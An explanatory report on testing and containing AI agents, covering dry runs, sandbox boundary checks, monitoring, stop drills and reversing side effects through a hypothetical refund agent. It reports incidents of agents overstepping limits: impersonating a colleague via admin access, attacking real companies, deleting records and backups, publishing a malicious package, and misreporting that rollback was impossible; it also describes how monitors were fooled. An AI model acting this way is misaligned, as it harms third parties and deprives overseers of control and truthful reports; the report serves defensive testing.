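Credentials without write permission make a dry run safer, but they also mean that its permissions differ from the live ones. A bad action may fail with an error message in the dry run, after which the agent tries something else, but the same action succeeds with the wider live credentials.

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent had logged in to the company chat as an administrator and used that access to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer. Nobody restored the account's name. A tester preparing an undo for "ask a colleague a question" would probably not have thought to include restoring an account's name.

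Undoing an action may also require permissions that the original action didn't. A key that allows refunds may not allow new charges, and the shop might discover this only after the agent has refunded the wrong customer.

### A different request the second time

A dry run tests the request that the model composed during that run. In live use the model composes the request again, and the details may differ even if the model chooses the same action. Zheng and colleagues ran four small models twice on the same scenarios, with the same random seeds but on different hardware. Each model chose the same action in both runs at least 96% of the time. But each request also included the record's version number, which matched in only 57% to 97% of cases, depending on the model.

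An undo written for one request may not correctly reverse another. Suppose the agent refunds 40 dollars in the dry run, but in live use it refunds 25 dollars and adds a 15-dollar voucher. An undo that charges the customer 40 dollars takes 15 dollars too much and leaves the voucher valid. An operator can avoid this by saving the tested request and sending exactly that request, as with a saved Terraform plan, but then the agent can't adapt to anything that has changed since the test. An undo that works from a record of what the agent did in live use is usually better.

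The agent may also act differently because it suspects it is being tested. Invented names, a database with only a dozen customers and an error message about a read-only environment are all clues. If the agent is more careful when it suspects a test, the dry run will make it look safer than it is. Its suspicion might affect whether it admits a mistake or starts a rollback at all, though it wouldn't affect whether a payment service accepts a charge.

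### Task success on simulated and live services

Several studies have compared agents on simulated and live services, but they measure whether the agent finishes a task, not whether anyone can undo its actions. In *WebChoreArena* (2025), GPT-5 succeeded on 48.3% of tedious web tasks on simulated sites and 31.4% on real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 36.8% to 24.3%, while GPT-4o rose from 3.4% to 5.7%. The 70 tasks on real sites were different from the simulated ones, which may explain some of the difference, and GPT-4o's 5.7% is only four successes. The three models ranked in the same order on both.

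*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a different project from *ClawsBench*, ran what amounts to a dry run on 144 live websites. The agents searched real pages and filled in real forms, and an interceptor blocked only the final request, such as the one that would place an order. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the 153 tasks, far below its results on older tests with imitation sites. Stronger models have appeared since, so the score is out of date.

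Poor simulation is not the only cause of the difference. For example, some of the sites blocked automated visitors. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that failures on live sites can come from the agent's limitations, the site's restrictions, or both.

The tasks that *ClawBench* excludes are more informative about rollback than its scores. It leaves out tasks with a chain of irreversible writes, where partial rollback would be hardest, because blocking one final request can't contain them. In the tasks it includes, the final request never reaches the site, so there is no order to cancel, and an agent could pass them all without any test of whether cancellation works.

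### What a better fixture can and can't fix

A better fixture would partly solve the shop's problem. On a copy that accepts writes, the refund changes the data, so an undo that does nothing or names the wrong order leaves that change in place and fails the test. Anyone who can build such a copy should test rollback on it before trying it on a live system.

The result applies to live use only as far as the copy's writes have the same effects as the real ones. The copy therefore closes some gaps much better than others:

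| Source of the gap | What a writable copy can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's own records | Whether the undo restores them | Records missing from the copy |
| Triggers and workflows | The effects of those installed in the copy | Effects inside other companies' systems |
| Changes by other people | Collisions that the tester schedules | How often they happen, and any the tester didn't think of |
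| Permissions | Whether the undo works under the live rules, if the copy has them | Limits that an outside service applies |
| Varying requests | Whether the undo copes with a sample of them | Rarer variants |

The most convincing copies run the same software as the live system. Gupta and colleagues' environment had realistic workflows because it ran on ServiceNow's own developer version. Zheng and colleagues found a flaw in one of their safeguards when they moved from a simulator to a real database. The safeguard compared the record's current version number with the number in the model's request. If the model had written the wrong number and another change happened to bring the record up to that number, the write went through. This allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. When the software around the model supplied the number instead, no unsafe writes went through.

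*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) reports that live business tools often have no isolated test environment, so it uses a language model to imitate 281 tools from a production catalogue. This is reasonable for comparing agents, but the model's replies can be inaccurate, and a rollback that works against an imitated tool may not work against the real one.

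No copy can test the reversal of effects that have left the system, and a writable copy can mislead the tester. If the shop uses a test mail server, the agent's email stays in a folder. Deleting it restores the folder to its earlier state, so deletion appears to be a working undo. The test passes because the copy includes the mailbox but not the customer, who in live use would already have read the message.

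A dry run also cannot test other parties' decisions. A copy of the payment service accepts the 40-dollar charge because a programmer made it do so. In live use, the customer's bank decides, and the customer may have cancelled the card or may dispute the charge. The tester can program the copy to refuse charges, which is a good way to check that the shop has a fallback, but the tester chooses the refusal rate. To learn whether a real charge goes through, the shop has to make one under controlled conditions, with money it can afford to lose.

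## How containment is tested

Before the shop makes even a one-dollar test charge, it needs to know that its agent can't charge anybody else and that somebody can stop it. It has to test these separately, because an agent confined to a test account may keep issuing refunds there after its operator presses stop, and an agent that stops instantly may already have emailed a stranger. Both tests have to run on the system the shop will actually use, since a configuration file shows only how that system is meant to behave.

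### An internet connection that nobody knew about

Anthropic uses capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well its models can attack computer systems. In these exercises, a model has to retrieve secret information from a fictional company's machines. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that the exercise was a simulation and that they had no internet access. In July 2026, after relying on this restriction for months, Anthropic learned that the machines did have internet access. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using.

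On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began reviewing its own records on July 23 only because of this disclosure. It saw signs of internet access and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. Among 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, it found three incidents involving six runs.

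In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data and, according to Anthropic's later assessment, deleted records. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model then gained access to more of that company's infrastructure. In the last run, an unreleased research model compromised a third company's application, then concluded that its target was real and stopped.

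The earliest of these runs dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. PyPI's security systems removed the package, but this did not reverse its effects on the 15 systems that had already run it. Only the company that owned the deleted records could restore them, and only if it had kept a copy.

The review was incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts missed a set from machines that also had internet access. In August, staff found this set while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found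 the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

In another case that summer, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave internet access to the model it was testing, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes. SoftwareSeni's *AI Models Escaped Safety Testing in July 2026* reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and systems in 10 of 122 runs.

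Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people have lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of a closed environment, while Anthropic had connected its models by accident, as Meta had in a similar case. A simple check before the run can find an accidental connection but probably won't find an unknown flaw. If the connection is deliberate, the tester has to check what the agent can do with it.

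### Trying the boundary before a run

A boundary check tests what the environment allows without waiting for an agent to try it. A script that tried to reach an outside server from one of the affected machines would have succeeded on its first attempt, revealing the open connection. Running the agent more often would have been a poor way to find it. Incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so a test of 300 runs would have had only about a 1.3% chance of including at least one.

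The tester first has to state which boundary the check covers. For example, an audit of an early run of *DreamBench-SWE*, a set of tests for software agents, found that agents could read files outside their assigned task and so could have reached the hidden answers. After a change to the setup, *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) claims only that the answers are absent from the agents' file system, and states that the agents still have network access. For the shop, the boundary might be one test account at the payment service, 20 test orders, email addresses that the shop owns and a total of 50 dollars.

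The tester then runs a script from the agent's own environment, with the agent's own credentials, that attempts several things the boundary should prevent. It might try to:

- connect to an outside server that the tester owns
- add a note to an order that isn't one of the 20
- email a staff member whose address isn't on the list
- refund one cent to the shop's own card through the live payment account

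Each attempt should be harmless even if it succeeds, because the tester doesn't yet know whether the boundary works. The script should also attempt something that must succeed, such as a permitted refund in the test account. Otherwise a script with a typo, or a machine with no network, would pass.

An error message on the agent's side does not prove that the boundary held. A firewall might let a request out and block only the reply, so the outside server would still receive the data. The tester should therefore check the log of the gateway that carries the agent's traffic and the log of the outside server, which should be empty.

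It is better to test containment with a script than to ask the agent to try a forbidden action, because the model may refuse and leave the barrier untested. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of 94 commands that a sandbox (a closed environment for running programs) should have denied. Only 66 of them tested the sandbox's controls. In the other 28 cases, the agent refused, the command couldn't run on that machine, it ran without doing anything, or the result was unclear. Five of the 66 took effect. One of these was a genuine failure of the boundary, because the sandbox kept the agent from writing files outside its workspace but did not prevent every deletion outside it. The shop should likewise test each kind of write separately, since a barrier against new refunds may not prevent changes to old ones.

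The tester should also check whether the effect that containment is meant to prevent occurred, rather than whether a control was switched on. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) tested nine security mechanisms on six coding agents and used fixed code to check whether each attack had its intended effect. Some effects still occurred by routes that a mechanism didn't cover. Cutting off the network and making files read-only both reduced successful attacks but also made the agents considerably less useful. Operators therefore have a reason to loosen a boundary later, and the earlier check doesn't cover the loosened version.

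A result for one agent also does not carry over to another. *HarnessSafe* (2026) ran 328 cases on seven widely used harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and carries out its calls. Containment depended on both the harness and the model. The combination with the best overall score had the worst score for one type of risk, 47, while the best score for that risk was 70. The shop should repeat the checks if it changes the harness or the model.

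### What scripted checks miss

Testers can only script the attacks they think of. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a container (a kind of sandbox) for testing small coding agents. Its developers attacked it with scripts whose outcomes a program could check. No attack broke the container's isolation in any round, but the developers found nine serious weaknesses in what the container shared with the machine around it, such as the model server and the programs that handled the agent's files afterwards. They concluded that withstanding the scripted attacks proved little.

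For the shop, the equivalent would be a program outside the boundary that acts on what the agent writes. Suppose the agent can't email customers but can edit a test order, and a nightly program emails the customer named on every edited order. The script's own email would fail, but the customer would still get one that night. The tester therefore has to list every program that reads the agent's output and put a harmless, recognisable value through each one.

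Anthropic's practices for its outside testers combine scripted and exploratory checks. Testers should run cyber evaluations without internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model's own service, and verify this configuration before every evaluation. Before they begin, they should also have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, and instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. This test should run without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task often try another way, which may take them outside the permitted area.

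One new practice is for testers to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt rather than "You do not have internet access". The second sentence was false in all four incidents, and it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated ones. The instruction still applies even if someone misconfigures the machine.

An agent can still ignore an instruction. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes limits that the operating system enforces on every process the agent starts, whatever the model does. Outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that the agent can't reconfigure, and the agent can write only to a small workspace. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on the environment's configuration and that it needed several layers, including explicit limits in the prompt and monitoring that can intervene during a run.

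### Watching from outside the agent

A boundary that holds at first may fail hours later, for example because an engineer adds a new tool. So a person or program has to monitor it throughout the run.

The watcher shouldn't rely on the agent's account of events. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, a judgement it later withdrew. When researchers reran the model from points partway through the incident and made it clearer that the environment was real, its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

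Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three main incidents. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 case, because it too accepted the reasoning that the environment was simulated and so nobody was being harmed. It caught the other incidents. The company's new live monitors caught this type of behaviour reliably. A network log would have been less vulnerable to this error, since it records the address at the other end of a connection regardless of the model's reasoning.

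Each of the runs involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, which also left plenty of time for someone to read a transcript during the run. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the runs finished. It has since added a classifier, a program that labels each action as it happens. If a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

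Some testers plant a target, often called a canary, that a properly contained agent should never touch, and count the contacts. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) reports that none of 14 runs of a security agent touched its canary. A fifteenth run produced no measurement, and the paper does not count it as a zero. Even with 14 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the true contact rate is about 19%. In a later experiment, however, 11 of 20 runs on one practice application fetched a page from an outside website, because part of the software automatically followed a link there. A canary detects only contact with itself, so testers also need the full list of addresses that the agent's machine contacted.

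The log should include attempts that the boundary blocked. In October 2026, the US standards agency NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published voluntary practices for AI training and evaluation. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these define a "near-miss" as an event that did not become an incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the shop's agent tries 40 times to open an order outside its list and fails each time, no customer is affected, but the shop learns that only the boundary prevented an incident.

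The agent must not be able to alter the log. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends that logging systems and stop mechanisms use accounts and machines that the agent cannot reach. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) also recommends that observations flow only from the agent's environment to the monitor, so that the agent gets no feedback that could reveal what the monitor notices.

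The system that receives a write often has the best outside record of it. An executive at the security company Mitiga makes this point in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, which counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party. One of these, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, went undetected for 72 days. The police would have had a record of the tip from the day it arrived, but no reason to connect it with an AI company's test.

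The shop can test its alarm by causing a harmless violation without warning the staff on duty, then timing how long they take to notice. It should also switch the monitor off once to find out whether anyone notices.

### Why "stopped" may not mean stopped

Once the alarm works, somebody has to be able to halt the agent, which can be done at several places. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes what each kind of halt leaves running. If the model provider stops answering requests, the program around the model continues, along with any tool calls it has already issued. If the operator cuts off one tool, the program may try again or find another. None of the legal instruments the paper surveys provides for a halt at several of these places at once.

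The stop button in an agent's own software may not prevent all further side effects. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. The tests ran small scripted workflows instead of a language model and recorded when the tool could no longer revoke each side effect. A framework failed if a side effect occurred after the framework had reported that the run was cancelled.

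All six frameworks failed in at least one arrangement. The five Python frameworks failed when the tool ran on a separate thread, a part of the program that Python cannot interrupt from outside. Three of them stopped cleanly when the same tool ran in a form that Python can interrupt. LangGraph.js, which uses JavaScript, failed even without a separate thread. An operator cannot tell from the stop button which arrangement is in use.

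Time limits had similar problems. In three of the frameworks, an effect occurred after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late work had finished and taken effect. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow its time limit to be set on a tool that it can't interrupt, which is inconvenient for developers but avoids giving the operator false assurance.

Khan considers approval requests the most serious case. Five of the frameworks let a developer require a person's approval before a sensitive action. In all five, another action from the same step could run while the program waited for an answer, so a refusal came too late to prevent it. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, and none of the 694 that came later did.

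This happens only if the model requests both actions together. On tasks that Khan wrote to allow it, GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. On more natural customer-service tasks, models made their writes one at a time, so the fault would rarely appear in ordinary use. It is also easy to miss in testing unless the tester deliberately requests both actions together.

Work can also continue after the program that started it has ended. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) argues that a closed process, a cancelled password, or a confirmed cancellation does not show that an agent has stopped. A task may be waiting in another company's queue, or the agent may have used its original credentials to obtain new ones that still work. Lu adds that a program may begin a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Stopping the agent would then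 trigger that task, so the operator has to disable the program first.

Groups of agents are harder to stop because one agent's mistake can spread to others that use its results. In an example from *Airlock* (2026), one agent produces a faulty result, and an agent on another team uses it to control a device. The first agent never assigned the second any work, so stopping the first agent and everything it had delegated would leave the device following bad instructions. Shutting down the second agent entirely would interrupt its legitimate control of the device.

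### Running a stop drill

A stop drill tests whether an operator can actually halt all of this. The tester fills a test account with harmless actions at every stage of progress, has the person on duty press the real stop button, and then checks the target systems for anything that happened afterwards. For the shop, the stages might look like this:

| Stage when the operator presses stop | Example | Required result |
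|---|---|---|
| Not started | The agent has read a complaint but hasn't asked for a refund | No refund request leaves |
| Waiting for approval | A large refund needs a manager's consent | The request closes, and a late "yes" does nothing |
| Waiting to retry | The payment service was busy, so the agent will try again in 30 seconds | No second attempt |
| Scheduled | An email is due to go out at 9 a.m. tomorrow | Nothing goes out at 9 a.m. |
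| Delegated | A second agent is updating the order | The second agent stops too |
| In flight | The payment service has received a refund request | The refund may or may not go through, but the shop finds out which |

The last row has a different requirement because the shop can't recall a request that has reached another company, so a stop can't guarantee that the request won't take effect.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a similar test for the software around a model. The tester stops the agent before it sends a request, while the reply is arriving, during a tool call, while an approval request is open, and while the agent is waiting to retry. After each stop, no new tool or model request may start, and no process the agent launched may still be running. The tester counts requests by their sequence numbers because timestamps can put two nearly simultaneous events in the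 wrong order.

Some faults appear only when two events coincide, so *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* has the tester repeat the drill thirty times for open approval requests. Thirty independent repeats would miss a fault that occurs in 10% of stops about 4% of the time, and one that occurs in 1% of stops about 74% of the time. For rarer faults, the tester would do better to force the coincidence, for example by having the manager approve the refund just as the operator presses stop.

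The drill also has to last long enough to catch delayed actions. If the agent can schedule an email for the next morning, the tester has to check the mailbox then. Lu recommends that an independent verifier look for running processes, pending tasks and access rights that still work. This is much easier than supervising the agent's decisions, because the verifier doesn't have to understand the task to see that a process is still running. If the verifier can't reach one of the systems involved, the drill has not shown that the agent stopped, even if the other systems show no activity.

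Operators have less to check if they first block the agent's routes to outside systems. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a sandbox that cuts all outgoing connections as soon as any stop begins, before it shuts down the programs inside. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every write must pass through and that refuses further writes from a cancelled run. The gate prevented the failures in all six frameworks, but only for writes that passed through it. Either method can also cause a lost acknowledgement if a refund request is already in flight.

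A containment test measures, among other things, how long it takes to stop the agent. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, after the testers killed the program that managed the runs, the agent's container was gone within 149 seconds and made no further model request. *Tracekit Box* checks for a remote order to stop every 2 seconds during a run's first minute and every 15 seconds after that. Delays of this size matter for an agent that trades shares, but for most operators the time taken to notice a problem will probably matter much more. At the shop's 2,000 refunds a month, a stop that takes 15 seconds would usually let no extra refund through, while an alarm that comes a day late would let through about 67. Anthropic stopped its evaluations on the day it first saw signs of a problem, but by then the earliest known incident was about six months old.

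### Asking the agent to stop

An operator can also tell the agent to stop, and a drill can measure whether it obeys. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a test in which an agent starts routine checks on a server and, after its first or second command, receives an order to halt. The testers count the commands the agent issues after the order. They separately record whether its final message mentions the order, because an agent can acknowledge an instruction and still carry on.

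Obedience is useful but unreliable as a safeguard. The research model that stopped on its own in Anthropic's third incident continued the attack in most cases when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript. In a simulated version of a badly configured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. These figures may not carry over to real systems, since the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

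In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, found that it couldn't, and went on to break into outside systems. An agent that concludes it should stop needs a working way to do so, and during the drill the tester should also confirm that using it ends the run.

Before restarting a stopped agent, operators should confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* (SI, for "super intelligence", is the agencies' term for advanced AI). The shop would repeat its boundary script and its drill, and check that no saved instruction will restart the old work.

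None of this undoes what the agent has already done. If the payment service accepted the refund before the operator pressed stop, the customer keeps the 40 dollars until the shop acts to recover it.

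## How live side effects are reversed

The shop's mistaken refund has already changed systems outside the agent. The shop can restore a saved copy of the earlier state, or it can compensate with a new action that offsets the refund. It could also have avoided the need for a reversal by holding the refund until somebody had checked it. None of these three mechanisms works for every side effect.

Operators often need to reverse an agent's actions. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of companies in which 79% of respondents had reversed something an agent did. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) collects 128 public reports of people using a recovery mechanism on real work. Recovery failed in 45 of them and was only partial in 54, so at most 29 recoveries were complete. People are more likely to post about a failure than a success, so the true failure rate is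 probably lower.

Little research is available to compare with these reports. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in their survey of agents that keep lasting records.

### Restoring a copy

Before software can restore anything, it has to save a copy. Wu and colleagues examined 12 agent systems and found that they save three different things:

- **The agent's own progress.** LangGraph and CrewAI, two libraries for building agents, save the conversation, the intermediate results and the agent's place in its task.
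- **The files it works on.** The coding agent Cline copies the project folder after it edits a file or runs a command. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, makes its copy just before a change.
- **The whole machine.** E2B, which rents out sandboxes, saves a sandbox's files and memory, including any programs that are running.

When something goes wrong, the operator picks an earlier copy and the software restores it. Changes to anything outside the copy are not reversed. The operator may be able to restore less than expected, because Hermes by default skips files over 10 MB and keeps only the last 20 copies of a project.

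*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system fast enough to save a copy of a sandbox after every tool call. It records only the files and memory that have changed since the last copy, and does much of this while the agent is waiting for the model to respond. In the paper's tests on administering computers and databases, saving copies added 1% to 3% to the time a task took.

Restoring the right things is harder. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* reports that one user of the coding agent Aider typed "/undo" to remove a bad edit and also lost some of their own unsaved work. A user of another agent, Kilo Code, found that its "revert" command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

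Git, which most programmers use to track versions of their files, has similar gaps. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 trials, based on five scripted failures, in which an agent damaged a project and Git was then used to restore it. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences because it ignores files that Git isn't tracking. A more thorough clean-up removed these differences, but normal work could resume in only 12 of the 15 trials because Git had not restored some changed file permissions. Chen and colleagues' own system left no differences, and work resumed in all 15 trials.

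A backup also has to survive the mistake it is meant to reverse. In April 2026, the software company PocketOS lost both its data and its backups when an AI agent deleted the storage volume that held them. Accounts of the eventual recovery differ, so the incident is poor evidence of how well a deleted volume can be restored. To guard against the same loss, the shop should keep its backups under an account that the agent's credentials can't access.

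In the Replit incident of July 2025, the backup copy of the database was sound, but the agent wrongly said that a rollback was impossible. A more trusting user might have spent days rebuilding the database by hand. Before an accident happens, an operator should check the storage system itself to see which copies exist.

### Why a restored agent may pay twice

The most expensive fault in restoring an agent from a saved copy is a repeated payment, which can happen when an operator returns the agent to its state before a payment without reversing the payment itself.

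*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send Bob 500 dollars. The agent creates a unique reference for the transfer, and the bank sends the money. The agent then asks another service to confirm receipt, gets a garbled reply and crashes. The framework restores the agent to a point just before the transfer, and the agent tries again with a new reference. The bank rejects repeated references, but this one is new, so the second transfer goes through and Bob receives 1,000 dollars in total. Both transfers look legitimate in the bank's records.

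To test this, Zheng and colleagues connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that checked for duplicate references. They saved a copy after the agent verified the payment details but before it paid. The agent made a duplicate payment in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without.

The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be chance. At 95% confidence, ten out of ten implies a true rate of at least 74%, and none out of ten implies a rate of at most 26%. The 100% figure doesn't estimate how often restored agents pay twice in practice, because the experiment used only one model and saved the copy at the worst possible point, before the payment. With a copy saved after the payment, the agent would have had a record of it.

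The agent framework LangGraph saves its state at the end of each step. If one step both issues a refund and waits for the receipt, a crash during the wait sends the agent back to a state saved before the refund. Giving the refund its own step shortens the time during which a crash can cause this, but the program can still crash after the payment service has acted and before LangGraph has saved the result. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found public complaints about repeated or stale side effects in all of them. None of the 12 guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

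Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also restore approvals it has already used. Suppose a manager gives the agent a single-use code to approve a large refund, and the agent uses it. If the operator then restores the agent to the moment after it received the code, the agent has the code again, and it appears unused. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a service that checked only whether such a code was genuine accepted it again both times, while a service that kept a list of used codes rejected every attempt.

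Wu and colleagues describe five ways in which a restore can go wrong even though the software does exactly what its documentation promises. The duplicate payment is the last of them:

| Fault | What happens | How it might look in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state | The copy omits something the agent relies on | The agent's notes say it has checked the refund rules, but the rules file has reverted to an older version |
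| Inconsistent copy | Parts of the copy date from different moments | The notes say the amount has been corrected to 40 dollars, but the draft refund still says 400 |
| Changed outside world | The copy is accurate but out of date | The notes say the customer wants a refund, but she has since accepted a replacement |
| Different second attempt | The agent repeats a step and gets another result | A manager approved a refund, and the restored agent uses the approval for a voucher |
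| Unrecorded external effect | Something happened after the copy, and the agent has no record of it | The agent refunds the order again, or can't find the reference number it needs to reverse the first refund |

Copying more of the machine helps with the first two faults but does little for the other three, because no copy of the shop's computers includes the customer's decisions or the payment service's ledger. Some products make the second fault easy to cause. Cline, for example, lets its user restore the files without the agent's history, or the history without the files. Wu and colleagues replayed 347 recorded tasks on each of five systems and found recovery failures in every system, though in different proportions.

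One remedy is to restore the files and programs but keep the agent's record of what it did. Guo and colleagues' system does this and adds a note that a rollback has taken place. The agent can then see that it made a payment and that the files have since changed.

The alternative is an effect log, a record of every write that the operator keeps outside the agent, where a restore can't erase it. Zheng and colleagues propose a program that checks each new tool call against this log after a restore. If the agent repeats an earlier payment, the program returns the bank's original reply instead of sending the payment again. If the new call differs in a way that matters, such as a different recipient, the program blocks it until someone explicitly confirms the change. A language model would judge whether two calls mean the same thing, and it could be wrong. Zheng and colleagues had not yet built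 the program, so its error rate is unknown.

Even a perfect restore helps only if the agent then acts differently. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs, but the share is probably lower for an agent like the shop's. The runs were mostly question-answering and programming exercises, and none of them changed a shared or third-party system, so there were no payments or emails that a restore would fail to undo.

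### Holding effects back until a check

Gray's rule is to defer irreversible actions, and Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, applies it to agents. Cordon sits between the agent and its tools and treats a whole task as one transaction.

When the agent changes a file, Cordon makes the change in a private copy of the workspace. Later reads come from the same copy, so the agent can see its own work while nobody else can. When the agent tries to do something externally visible, such as sending a message, Cordon puts the request in an outbox. Each entry in the outbox records:

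- where the request is going and what it contains
- which earlier results the agent used to write it
- whether the agent has the authority to send it
- an idempotency key, in case Cordon has to send it again
- whether it is still waiting, sent or cancelled

At the end of the task, Cordon checks all the changes and messages together. If they pass, it records everything it is about to commit, then applies the file changes and releases the messages. If they fail, it deletes the private copy and cancels whatever is still in the outbox. This rollback took a median of about 4 milliseconds.

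Checking the whole task can reveal problems that checking each step separately would miss. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating a fault in a company's software reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and prepares a message to the engineers on duty. Each step is reasonable, but together they could put the key in a chat channel. Cordon tracks which earlier results each new result came from, so it can stop the message even if the summary has reworded the secret.

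Cordon also uses the list of intended changes to recover if it crashes. If the crash came before any command ran, Cordon cancels the task. If commands were partway through, it requests human review because it can't determine how far they got. If it had already approved the task, it uses the list to finish applying the file changes, or to reverse them if the files no longer match. It resends a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete.

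Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect, such as a mass deletion or a leaked secret. Without protection, all 45 effects occurred. Stand-ins for existing defences prevented 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon prevented all 45. The comparison favours Cordon, because the same team designed the workflows, the rules and the stand-ins. It shows that the method works on the kinds of harm its designers anticipated. On ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

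Holding an effect prevents a mistake only if the check that releases it can detect that mistake. The shop's agent has permission to refund any order, and the mistaken refund to order 7731 leaks no secret, so a check on permissions and secrets would release it on schedule. To catch it, the shop would need a check that compares the order number in the refund with the one in the complaint.

Some effects can't wait for the end of the task:

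- The agent may need the result for its next step. A hotel issues a booking reference only after it accepts the booking, and a website sends a login code only after someone asks for one.
- The delay may itself do harm, for example when the agent is blocking a stolen card or buying the last seat on a flight.
- A customer in a live chat is waiting for an answer.
- A tool may act through a channel that the holding software can't intercept. Cordon either refuses such tools or records that they have crossed its boundary, and it doesn't claim to be able to reverse what they did.

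Holding an external request, such as a refund, also causes a problem seen in dry runs: the agent looks for the refund, doesn't find it and submits another request. The software has to notify the agent explicitly that the first request is waiting.

The longer an effect waits, the more likely the facts behind it have changed. If each open order changes at random about once an hour, an order has a 63% chance (1 − *e*⁻¹) of changing while its refund waits an hour for a manager's approval. The shop should therefore check the order again when it releases the refund.

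Holding back a side effect helps only until Cordon releases it. After that, Cordon has a record of what it sent, where it sent it and on whose authority, but somebody still has to do the repair.

### Compensation

Of the three mechanisms, only compensation can address an effect after it has reached another company. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation can repair some of the resulting state but can't erase the fact that the original action happened. For example, a customer's bank statement will show both the refund and the charge that reversed it.

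Compensation is also the mechanism with the widest gap between research and practice. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* compares the guarantees researchers have developed with what agent software provides, and finds no counterpart to compensation in that software. The systems below are therefore mostly research prototypes.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly complete design that works with existing agents. RAC logs each tool call before it runs and adds the result afterwards. If a call fails, RAC retries it when the fault looks temporary, and otherwise has a language model look for another tool that could do the job. If that also fails, RAC works backwards through the log and compensates for each completed action. It then updates the agent's context with a summary of what happened, so the agent doesn't continue as if the actions still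 stood.

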